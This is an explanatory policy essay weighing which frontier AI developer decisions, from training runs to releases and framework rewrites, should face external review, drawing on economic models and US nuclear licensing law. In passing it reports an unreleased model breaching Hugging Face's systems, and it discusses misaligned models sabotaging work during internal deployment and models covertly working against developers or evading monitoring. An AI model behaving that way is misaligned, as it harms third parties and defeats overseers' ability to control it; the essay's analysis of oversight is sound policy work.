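# Which frontier AI safety decisions should require external review and which should be left to developers

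## The decisions frontier developers make and the ways law can reach them

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Over the life of each model, they make decisions that can affect public safety, from whether to train it to when to take it off the market. Unless a statute provides otherwise, the company makes these decisions alone and is accountable for them afterwards under general law, such as liability for harm.

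*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for outside control and gave three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear in a new model without warning, a developer cannot reliably prevent users from misusing a model once it is released, and the abilities spread quickly to others. The paper proposed common safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement as strong as requiring a license to deploy a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. Legislators have mostly chosen milder rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the most demanding US state proposals failed, while bills closer to existing industry practice became law.

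Frontier developers have already written safety frameworks, which set out how they will look for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks usually rely on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a dangerous field, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, at which the developer promises stronger protection. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. All twelve frameworks include protections at release and eleven address model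 theft, but only eight state conditions under which the company would halt development.

### From the training run to release

An imaginary model, Heron, can illustrate these decisions. Its developer already sells a coding assistant and expects Heron to be far better at finding flaws in software.

Heron's training run begins in January. The decision to start a run involves safety as well as money and chips, because a model can do damage long before its release. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. Reinforcement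 learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries, though OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration. The proposal covers the decision to continue a run, which a developer makes as results come in, after deciding to start it.

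Training produces the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies them can run Heron without the developer's safeguards. No company can defend against every thief, so it has to choose which ones to plan for. It can make that choice in a footnote. According to the version history in Anthropic (2026), the company amended a footnote in May 2025 so that its security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

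Model evaluations come next. They test what a model can do or tends to do. For biological weapons, a developer may put expert questions to the model or run a trial to see how much it helps novices. The result depends heavily on how hard the testers try, and weak testing makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Setting the threshold is a separate choice, and applying it also takes judgment. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If Heron breaks into six of ten practice networks and its developer's threshold refers to "well-defended systems", somebody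 has to decide whether those six networks were well defended.

In March the developer gives Heron to its own engineers. This is internal deployment, the use of a model within the company, whether or not outsiders ever see it. It carries a risk that a public chatbot mostly does not, because the model may be writing code and analyzing test results for its own successor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats this as the most likely near-term setting for sabotage by a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than those it has already publicly analyzed. The model may be in use throughout those 30 days. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by contrast, a model must undergo a safety review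 before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The company's own bodies conduct and oversee these reviews.

Alongside these decisions, developers choose safeguards. For outside users, the main ones are classifiers (smaller models that block dangerous requests and answers), checks on who the customer is, and monitoring for misuse. Inside the company, the main ones are isolated computers and monitoring of the model's actions. Safeguards cost money, partly because they use computing power. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power the monitored models use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). How many harmless requests a classifier may block is as much a commercial question as a safety one, and people who know the product in detail are best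 placed to answer it.

Anderljung and colleagues described a range of release options between unrestricted deployment and none. A developer can offer a model to a few selected customers, to paying users through its own servers, or to everyone as open weights, which people download and run themselves. Only the release of open weights is irreversible, because once copies are in circulation, the developer can no longer watch how people use the model, tighten its filters or take it back. Heron's developer keeps the weights closed and offers the model to security firms in June and to the public in July.

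### After release

In September Heron keeps its name but gets an update that changes its risk by letting it work unattended for days with a customer's passwords. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They want findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A rule that applies only when a developer launches a new model would not cover Heron's update.

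In October a criminal uses Heron to break into a hospital's computers. The developer must decide whether this counts as a serious incident, whom to tell, and whether to keep the service running while it investigates. The last choice overlaps with the decision to pause or withdraw a model, which companies do sometimes make. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, the Hugging Face breach and preliminary evidence that the company's coming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI later held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to gain more time to meet its safety standards. It did not need anyone outside the company to agree to either step or to the resumption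 of training.

The last decision, whether to rewrite the safety framework, governs all the others. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some changes were clarifications, but the February 2026 rewrite went much further. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry and cannot promise unilaterally. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, argues that this approach is on balance more honest, and that candor about constraints is better than commitments a company would not keep in practice. OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in 2026, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it.

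There may be good reasons for each revision, since nobody writing in 2023 knew what the models of 2026 would be like. But revisions create a problem for legislators if the law requires only that a company follow its current framework. Heron's developer could raise its cyber threshold in May, between internal use and release, and comply with the law both before and after the change. It could then release Heron even though the model would have failed under the April rules.

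### Degrees of compulsion

Law can reach any of these decisions more or less firmly. The table runs from the weakest form to the strongest.

| Degree | What the developer must do | In Heron's case |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Make a document public | The company posts its framework and a summary of Heron's test results |
| Report to government | Send information to an agency, in confidence where necessary | The company tells the agency that Heron has crossed its cyber threshold |
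| Submit to review | Give outsiders access and let them reach findings | An outside team tests Heron and reads the internal risk report |
| Answer the findings | Fix each problem or explain in writing why not | The team doubts the filters, and the company must respond |
| Obtain prior approval | Wait until an outside body agrees | Heron stays off the market until the body consents |
| Obey a halt order | Stop an activity or withdraw a model on command | The agency takes Heron offline after the hospital break-in |

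A statute can use a high degree without the lower ones, so a government may be able to halt a model it has never examined. The US government came close to this in June 2026, when it used export-control powers to bar non-US citizens from two Anthropic models. When a developer needs prior approval, a slow or understaffed agency stops the release by doing nothing, but when the agency can only order a halt, the release goes ahead unless someone in government notices the danger in time.

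"Mandatory external review" can refer to at least three rows of this table. A developer may have to let reviewers in but be free to ignore them, may have to respond to their findings, or may have to wait for their consent. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction for reviews that companies commission voluntarily. A finding of noncompliance could delay nothing, delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. Even the most comprehensive package the paper suggests would delay actions only for noncompliance in key areas.

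CSIS found that the final California and New York laws require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois made the evaluation itself mandatory. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have also voluntarily agreed to let a federal center test their models before release.

### Four things a reviewer can examine

Reviews also differ in what they examine. The narrowest check only whether a developer followed its own framework, so a company with a lax framework can pass every year. Anthropic commissions a compliance review like this about once a year, and its policy limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough.

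A reviewer can instead examine the model's capabilities by running evaluations independently of the developer. This produces the hardest evidence of the four, but it leaves out much that matters. A test of Heron's skill at breaking into networks does not show whether a thief could steal the weights or whether the company's monitoring staff would notice an attack. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that auditors should look at the whole organization, including internal deployment, information security and how the company makes safety decisions.

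A developer's risk assessment is its reasoning from a model's capabilities, safeguards and likely attackers to a conclusion about the remaining danger. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the evidence for it includes outside research, expert advice and monitoring after release as well as model evaluations. An outside reviewer can accept the conclusion and still dispute a step in the reasoning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A law therefore has to specify whether consequences follow from disagreement with the conclusion or with a step in the reasoning. METR had unusually good access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR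 employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff had Anthropic hardware, office space and internal tools, and they could publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions.

Unlike the risk assessment, the decision to release weighs the remaining risk against the benefits, so two people can agree on every fact in the assessment and still disagree about whether to release. At Anthropic, outside reviewers can comment but have no vote. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on development and deployment. If the argument for going ahead rests largely on competitors' models being just as risky, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report.

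The agreements that OpenAI announced in November 2026 give four assessors different tasks, none of which is to judge whether OpenAI should release a model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers and examine whether existing safeguards would catch them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on the largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

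Four such reviews of Heron could produce four different results. Its developer fully complied with its framework, after raising the threshold in May. The capability test results are alarming. The risk assessment is careful but relies too heavily on the filters. No outsider has given an opinion on the release itself, because nobody asked for one. A newspaper could truthfully report that Heron had "passed external review" based on the first result alone.

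A legislator considering mandatory external review therefore has to specify which decisions it would cover, how strongly the law would compel it, and who would conduct it. For Heron, for example, the law could require the developer to have a government laboratory review its decision to start internal deployment and to respond to a private auditor's findings on its risk report, but let it choose its own filters.

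## Tests for deciding when outside review should be compulsory

Outside review takes time and money, and a statute that required it for every decision about Heron would waste scarce experts' time on trivial matters. Six considerations help identify the decisions that need it: who suffers if the developer is wrong, whether anyone can undo the mistake, whether the developer has a stake in the answer, whether competition pushes it toward a choice it would rather not make, whether an outsider could tell a good decision from a bad one, and what drawbacks the review would have, including the reviewer's own mistakes.

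### Where the developer's incentives fall short

Economists usually begin with liability. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes has good reason to take care and may not need outside supervision. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) found that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four things: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

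Frontier developers know more about their models than regulators do, which is a reason to leave decisions with them. But they may be unable to pay for a disaster. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, noted that firms as well as individuals can face court judgments larger than their assets and insurance. Shavell (2005) later modeled individuals in this position and showed that they take part in risky activities too often and take too little care. Many of the model's conclusions should also hold for firms. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, compare frontier AI with nuclear power, where the damage from an accident could exceed what the whole industry could pay. Victims may also never sue. A hospital, for example, may not find out that the criminal who broke into its computers used Heron.

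Other mistakes mainly hurt the developer. If Heron's filters block too many harmless requests, customers complain or leave, so the company has good reason to fix the problem without a regulator's help.

A conflict of interest is a weaker reason to require outside review than it seems, because every business profits from its own products. The conflict matters most when the evidence is ambiguous and the company controls it. The employees who decide whether six practice networks were "well defended" work for a firm that will lose sales if they say yes. They may be honest and still give Heron the benefit of the doubt.

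Competition can stop a developer from being as careful as it wants to be. Kierans and colleagues note that it rewards racing ahead at the expense of thorough safety work, and Anthropic has said that it cannot commit alone to the measures it recommends for the whole industry. A law that makes every developer wait removes much of the penalty for waiting, but only for the companies it covers, and a competitor abroad may gain the time that domestic companies lose. This argument is stronger for some duties than for others, because a developer can lose customers by delaying a release for two months but loses very little by publishing a safety framework.

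### What a review can achieve

If a developer can reverse a decision, later correction can partly replace review in advance. Heron's developer can take the hosted model offline in an afternoon, but it could never recall open weights or a stolen copy. Decisions are often only partly reversible, though. Switching Heron off would not restore records that a hospital had already lost, so the test should be how much harm would occur before anyone reacted.

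Review also needs something an outsider can check. A security specialist can try to steal the weights, and an auditor can check whether staff followed a procedure. Predicting what a half-finished training run will produce is much harder. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training and may sometimes be indeterminate until it ends. A reviewer who had to approve the run on safety grounds could do little more than guess.

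Reviewers make mistakes, passing dangerous models and holding up safe ones. Schwartzstein and Shleifer built an economic model in which regulators and courts both misjudge whether a firm's precautions are worthwhile, and the best legal arrangement depends partly on how competent each of them is. They found that letting regulation replace lawsuits may be efficient when an activity's benefits to society exceed the expected harm from careless firms. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that using both is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and firms often don't pay for the harm they cause. On that view, a developer that passes a compulsory review should remain liable if its model does harm.

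### A worked example

A small model with invented numbers combines these tests. It uses five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the developer's decision is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that review catches the mistake.
- *H* is the total harm if nobody catches it.
- *s* is the share of *H* that the developer itself would bear.
- *K* is the cost of the review plus the expected cost of wrongly delaying a safe decision.

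Review prevents an average of *pdH* in harm, so it is worthwhile when *pdH* exceeds *K*. The developer counts only its own share of that harm, *spdH*. If *spdH* also exceeds *K*, the developer has reason to arrange a review without a law requiring it. Compulsion is therefore useful only when *K* lies between *spdH* and *pdH*.

Suppose that the chance of a mistake is 2%, review catches half of mistakes, and *K* is $20 million.

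| Case | *H* | *s* | Society's gain, *pdH* | Developer's gain, *spdH* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large harm, mostly to outsiders | $10 billion | 0.1 | $100 million | $10 million | Compel review |
| Smaller harm | $200 million | 0.1 | $2 million | $0.2 million | Leave it: review costs more than it saves |
| Large harm, half of it to the developer | $10 billion | 0.5 | $100 million | $50 million | Leave it: the developer will seek review anyway |

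With these figures, review is worth its cost when *H* exceeds $2 billion. If *H* is $10 billion, the developer will arrange review voluntarily once its share of *H* exceeds 20%.

The share depends on both of the weaknesses in liability that Shavell identified. Suppose the developer could pay at most $4 billion and victims have a one in four chance of tracing the harm and winning in court. Its expected bill for a $10 billion disaster is $1 billion, so *s* is 0.1. For a $40 billion disaster, the expected bill is still $1 billion. Society's gain from review rises to $400 million, but the developer's gain stays at $10 million. Once damages exceed what a company can pay, liability gives it no further reason to guard against a larger disaster.

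The other tests change the remaining quantities. If an outsider can barely judge the matter and *d* falls to 5%, society's gain from the first case drops to $10 million and the review is no longer worth its cost. The gain also drops to $10 million if a prompt halt order would limit the harm to $1 billion, so reversible decisions need less review in advance.

Conflict of interest and competition can make compulsory review useful even when the developer bears half the harm. A developer that optimistically puts the chance of a mistake at 0.2% would expect to gain only $5 million from review, and would refuse it. A developer with a realistic estimate would also refuse if customers switching to a rival during the delay cost it $60 million. Society would lose much less, because those customers would still have a model to use.

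*K* deserves as much scrutiny as *H*. Suppose a review costs $5 million and has a 15% chance of wrongly delaying a safe model for a month, which would cost $100 million. *K* is then $20 million. If the agency takes six months and the cost of delay rises in proportion, *K* rises to $95 million, and nearly all of society's gain disappears.

### Acting without knowing the odds

Nobody has good figures for *p* or *H*. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but frontier models have no comparable record, and what evidence exists comes from earlier models that differ from each new one. In August 2026 Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way, who supports compulsory vetting, still described catastrophic effects such as AI-assisted bioweapons as theoretical, but he did not say the same of the underlying abilities, especially in hacking.

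Modest disagreements about the odds can change whether a review seems worth its cost. For a $10 billion harm, the review in the example pays for itself if *p* exceeds 1 in 250, so an expert who puts the risk at 1 in 50 will support it and one who puts it at 1 in 1,000 will not. If *H* is $1 trillion, the break-even point falls to 1 in 25,000, and no available test can distinguish a risk of that size from one ten times smaller. People can therefore use this calculation to justify almost any mandate by assuming a large enough disaster, or to reject almost any by assuming a small enough probability.

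The model therefore doesn't determine where the line belongs, but it can be used to identify the duties whose value depends least on estimates of the danger. If a report to government costs $100,000 and uncovers only one mistake in twenty, it is still worthwhile for a potential harm of $10 billion when *p* exceeds 1 in 5,000. People with very different views of the danger could agree to require it. Such low-cost duties also improve the estimates on which any stronger duty would be based. Ball and Ramakrishnan are themselves quite uncertain how large the risks are, and they consider reducing this uncertainty arguably the main task of frontier AI regulation for now.

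They also warn that a law can make the ignorance worse if its duties apply only once a developer finds a dangerous property in its model, because the developer then has a reason not to look. A duty to investigate should therefore apply whatever the developer expects to find.

### How to write the duty

A legislator who makes something compulsory must still choose how precisely to define it. A rule, such as a speed limit, sets out what is required in advance. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves a court or agency to work that out later. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyzes the choice in terms of cost. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to comply if they can cheaply find out what the law requires before they act.

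Writing a detailed speed limit is worth the effort because millions of drivers use it every day. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier AI developers in the United States, and a detailed rule for so few companies may be out of date before they have applied it many times. That favors broad standards. But if a court decides what a standard requires only after a disaster, that is too late for an open-weight release. One solution is to combine a precise rule about procedure, such as a deadline for giving a reviewer access, with a broad standard for what the reviewer assesses.

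Another approach is to regulate how a company plans. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three points at which law can intervene. It can prescribe the equipment or methods a firm uses, set the results it must achieve, or require it to analyze its own hazards and plan how to control them. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the third option, management-based regulation, suits industries where results are hard to measure and where firms differ from one another or change quickly. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. A regulator cannot measure the probability of a catastrophe as it would measure chimney smoke, and a safeguard that works for this year's models may not work for next year's.

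American food law has used this method since the 1990s. Meat and poultry processors must identify the points in production where they can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, set a limit for each point, monitor it and plan how to correct any breach. They do not need government approval for the plan, but inspectors can later find it inadequate. Firms that handle dangerous chemicals have similar duties under a 1992 federal regulation, which also requires a compliance audit every three years.

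A law can require the plan, its implementation, or both. Coglianese and Lazer compare what planning costs a firm with what the firm expects to gain from carrying out the plan, and then with what it actually gains:

- If planning looks worthwhile and the plan turns out to be profitable, the firm needs no mandate.
- If planning looks too expensive but the plan would pay off, the law need only require planning.
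- If planning looks worthwhile but the plan turns out to lose money for the firm, the law must require implementation.
- If planning looks too expensive and the plan would lose money, the law must require both. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case.

Massachusetts requires firms that use toxic chemicals to study their use and plan how to reduce it, but does not require them to carry out the plan. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This is some evidence that required planning works for measures that save a firm money, but it is weaker evidence for measures such as protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service, which may cost a developer more than the weights are worth to it.

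If a law requires a firm only to carry out the plans it makes, the firm may avoid planning, or hide options that would be good for the public but expensive for itself. A law that only requires frontier developers to follow their own safety frameworks has this weakness, so it also needs to specify what a framework must contain.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) applied similar reasoning to nine safety practices. They concluded that lawmakers could already write fairly specific rules about what developers report, because the relevant categories of information are reasonably clear and companies have reasons to withhold some of it. They preferred broad principles for model evaluations, capability thresholds and measures against misuse, and placed security in between. They favored principles for evaluations because a developer's own staff often know best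 how to draw out what its model can do, so an outsider's detailed protocol might produce a worse test.

Schuett and colleagues proposed that regulators and third parties closely oversee developers' compliance with these principles, and that some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices. Their stated assumptions include that safety practices are immature, that regulators lack expertise, and that regulators can still judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They expect more of the principles to become rules as methods become established and regulators learn.

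Ball and Ramakrishnan want the duty of outside review to apply to the company instead of the individual model. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They draw a comparison with banking, where a failure in a firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. A rule about models would miss a developer that let a spy steal a valuable algorithm or quietly abolished its own safety committee. It could also miss two models that would each pass a test alone but are dangerous when used together.

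Under a law about models, lawyers would argue over whether Heron became a new model in September, when an update let it use a customer's passwords and work unattended for days. A law about companies would instead require the developer to disclose any major decision likely to increase capabilities substantially or add a marked risk of severe harm, whether or not it called the result a new model.

A company might try to avoid coverage by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be conspicuous in such a small industry. Their response is weaker on dangerous models from smaller developers, and they admit that they have no very good answer if such models spread widely. The approach also leaves open how much to require of the companies it covers, which could range from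 annual disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive.

### For and against broad prior approval

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues that no frontier model should reach the American public until an independent body has judged it safe to release. The United States already vets medicines and nuclear technology in advance. Sexton also cites cars, but that comparison is weaker because American carmakers certify their own vehicles. Under a voluntary system, a developer can withdraw from testing at any time, and the federal center that does the testing has a budget of only $15 million. Requiring approval would also force somebody outside the company to decide whether the model is safe to release, a question that none of the four reviews of Heron answered. Because approval comes before the harm, it is the only degree of compulsion that can fully protect against an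 irreversible release.

The most serious difficulty is that the same power covers safe models. Sexton acknowledges that developers release models every few months while some government agencies take years, and that a president could use control over releases for purposes other than safety. He would also consider licensed private reviewers, but developers would pay them, and they could end up approving models without real scrutiny. His remedies include time limits on decisions, early access for organizations that defend critical infrastructure, and a budget of at least $100 million a year for the federal center. Early access would matter for Heron, because a delay would otherwise deprive security firms of a tool for finding flaws before criminals do. These measures would lower *K*, but requiring approval for a minor update would still be a poor use of reviewers' time, and it would still not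 prevent harm during internal deployment, before the developer asks to release anything.

The first argument for giving developers wide discretion is that they know their own systems. A developer can change a filter the day it fails, while an agency would first have to understand the problem. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that government power over releases would probably lead to industry capture, political favoritism and legal uncertainty. It is especially worried about retaliation, because AI can produce expressive content, which gives officials a motive to punish companies whose models produce content they dislike.

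A developer that is free to make its own safety decisions can still be liable for negligence. Kierans and colleagues note that American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even if the whole industry did less. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat owner had breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although such receivers were not yet common. Voluntary safety standards can therefore gain legal force as evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done.

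Leaving a decision to the developer and relying on liability works well for harms that the developer can pay for and a victim can trace. It fails for larger or untraceable harms, for the reasons Shavell gave. The developer's superior knowledge also does not help the public if the developer has little reason to use or reveal it. Coglianese and Lazer make this point about firms in general, and it supports duties to disclose and explain even where the developer makes the final decision.

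The risk of political abuse also gives some reason to favor an approval statute. The US government had no such statute when it suspended access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. The Cato Institute still considers prior approval undesirable, but it describes the informal system as in some respects worse than formal licensing, because a statute would at least require published reasons and a chance to appeal. Sexton likewise objects to decisions that depend on a company's relationship with the White House. A new statute would reduce the danger only if it also limited the older powers, because a hostile administration could otherwise use both.

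These arguments support requiring prior approval for the few irreversible decisions that could cause very great harm. For other dangerous decisions, requiring developers to submit to review and respond to the findings provides much of the benefit without giving a slow agency a veto.

### The tests applied

The table applies the six tests to the decisions that Heron's developer made. It is not a statement of the law in any jurisdiction.

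| Decision | What the tests favor | How to write the duty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start or continue a training run | Report the largest runs; submit containment to review | Require a plan and its implementation | Outsiders can check containment but cannot predict what training will produce |
| Protect the weights | Submit to review and answer the findings | Standard, with some specific rules | Theft is irreversible, and specialists can test the defenses |
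| Evaluate the model and apply thresholds | Submit to review and answer the findings | Standard for the tests; rule on reviewers' access | The developer has a stake in an ambiguous result |
| Begin internal deployment | Submit to a short review and answer the findings | Require a plan and its implementation | Harm can reach outsiders who do not know the model exists |
| Choose filters and monitoring methods | Discretion, within a reviewed risk report | Broad principle | The developer knows the product and can correct mistakes quickly |
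| Release a hosted model | Submit to review before release and answer the findings | Standard, with a deadline for the reviewer | The developer can withdraw the model, though some harm may come first |
| Release open weights with severe capabilities | Obtain prior approval | Rule on procedure; standard on acceptable risk | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Update a released model | Discretion for minor changes; disclosure and review for major ones | Duty on the company, however it labels the change | Most updates are harmless, but some create new risks |
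| Report a serious incident | Report to government | Specific rule | Reporting is cheap, and companies have reasons to stay silent |
| Pause or withdraw a model | Discretion to stop; obey a halt order in an emergency | Standard, with published reasons and appeal | Outsiders suffer more from a refusal to stop than from a needless pause |
| Rewrite the safety framework | Publish changes; submit weaker thresholds to review before they take effect | Specific rule | A change here can empty the other duties of content |

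The entry for hosted models is the least certain because it depends on someone noticing the harm and stopping it before most of it has occurred. If Heron could help attackers damage thousands of networks within hours, a halt order would arrive too late, and the case for prior approval would be nearly as strong as for open weights. For a model whose main danger is slow and visible, such as one that makes ordinary fraud somewhat cheaper, the burden of even compulsory review before release might outweigh the benefits.

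## How nuclear, aviation, medical device and labor law divide such decisions

Lawmakers have sorted company decisions this way in other industries for decades. Nuclear plant operators and makers of medical devices and aircraft constantly change what they run or sell, and they need approval for only some of those changes. American employers must negotiate with a union over some decisions but can make others alone. In each field, the company is usually the first to judge which category a decision falls into. Heron's developer would do the same under a law that required review only of major updates.

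### Nuclear plants

The license for a US nuclear plant is based on a safety analysis report, in which the operator describes the plant, the accidents that could happen there and the calculations showing that the safety systems would handle them. Over the following decades the operator replaces pumps, rewrites procedures and installs new instruments. Since 1962, section 50.59, a federal regulation now enforced by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has let operators make many of these changes without prior approval.

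Under the current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, an operator always needs a license amendment to change the technical specifications, which are the operating limits written into the license. It also needs one for any change that would do at least one of eight things:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the safety report analyzes
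- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an analyzed accident
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
- make a new type of accident possible
- make possible a malfunction with a different result from any in the report
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
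- depart from the report's method of calculating safety

If none of these applies, the operator can go ahead. It must keep a written evaluation explaining why it did not need an amendment, and at least every 24 months it must send the NRC a brief description of its changes with a summary of each evaluation. All eight criteria refer to the safety analysis report. The operator uses them to judge whether the plant would differ from the one the NRC licensed, which is easier than judging whether the plant is safe.

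The test used before 1999 was shorter but caused more trouble. An operator needed approval for any change involving an "unreviewed safety question". A change raised one if the probability or consequences of an analyzed accident or malfunction "may be increased", if it might create a new type of accident or malfunction, or if it reduced a "margin of safety" on which the technical specifications relied. Read literally, "may be increased" covers almost any change, since nobody can prove that a new valve won't fail more often than the old one. The industry wrote its own guidance in 1989, which the NRC neither endorsed nor rejected.

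The question became urgent in 1995, after the NRC's inspector general reported on how the Millstone 1 plant in Connecticut unloaded its reactor core. In a letter that November, a commissioner asked the staff how inspectors should review changes under section 50.59 and check that operators kept to their safety reports (NRC 1995). The staff found several places where the rule was unclear or where they and the industry read it differently. The agency acknowledged in its proposal to rewrite the rule, *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (NRC 1998), that these differences had contributed to disputed enforcement findings. It also said that a strict reading would tie up engineers and regulators in reviews of trivial changes, while a loose one could let safety margins erode unnoticed, particularly through the combined effect of many small changes.

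The final rule, NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), dropped the phrase "unreviewed safety question" because it confused whether a change was safe with whether the NRC had to review it first. The rule also replaced "may be increased" with "more than a minimal increase". Some commenters thought the new wording too vague and asked for numbers. For radiation doses, most commenters preferred a formula under which an increase is minimal if it is no more than 10% of the gap between the calculated accident dose and the regulatory guideline. The industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2000 adopted this formula.

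In a hypothetical case where the calculated dose is 5 units and the guideline is 25, the gap is 20, so the operator can make a change that adds up to 2 units without approval. The next change starts from 7 units and can add up to 1.8. After ten changes of the maximum size, the calculated dose would be about 18 units, more than three times the original figure, although each increase was minimal. The formula lets small increases accumulate, but this is tolerable because the dose can never pass the guideline.

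The best-known failure under the new rule happened at San Onofre in California, where Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in two reactors in 2010 and 2011. A steam generator is a heat exchanger whose thousands of thin tubes separate the radioactive water from the reactor from the water that drives the turbine. Edison concluded in a written evaluation that the replacement needed no license amendment apart from some changes to the technical specifications. NRC inspectors reviewed the evaluation and found nothing wrong. In January 2012 a tube leaked, and Edison then found serious wear in more than 100 others. The public received a negligible dose of radiation, but neither reactor ever generated power again.

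NRC managers defended the rule in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015). They traced the wear to a design error that nobody had recognized, so Edison could not have considered it when applying the eight criteria. They pointed out that section 50.59 is meant to determine whether the NRC must review a change, not to verify the design, which separate quality-control rules cover. They also noted that inspectors only sample an operator's evaluations.

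The agency's inspector general was more critical, finding that the NRC had missed a chance in 2009 to notice the design changes, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight* quoted the finding that there was "no assurance" the NRC had been right to accept that Edison needed no amendment. A former regional official told investigators that the generators were "basically unlicensable".

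These accounts are compatible. A company that does not know about a danger will honestly report that its change adds none, and an inspector who reads the company's paperwork will probably agree. A full license review might have led other engineers to check the underlying calculations, though nobody can show that they would have found the error. An AI developer could make the same mistake. If Heron's developer does not know that an update has made the model much better at deceiving people, it will classify the update as minor.

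A 2025 executive order required the NRC to rewrite its regulations, and in July 2026 the agency's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed two changes to section 50.59 that would move the line again, this time to give operators more freedom. Operators could use calculated probabilities of core damage and of a large early release of radiation to show that an increase in accident frequency or equipment failure is minimal. They could also adopt new methods of calculation without approval if the NRC had already approved their program for validating such methods. The agency would then review how a company validates its methods instead of reviewing each one, an approach close to the company-level regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan want for AI.

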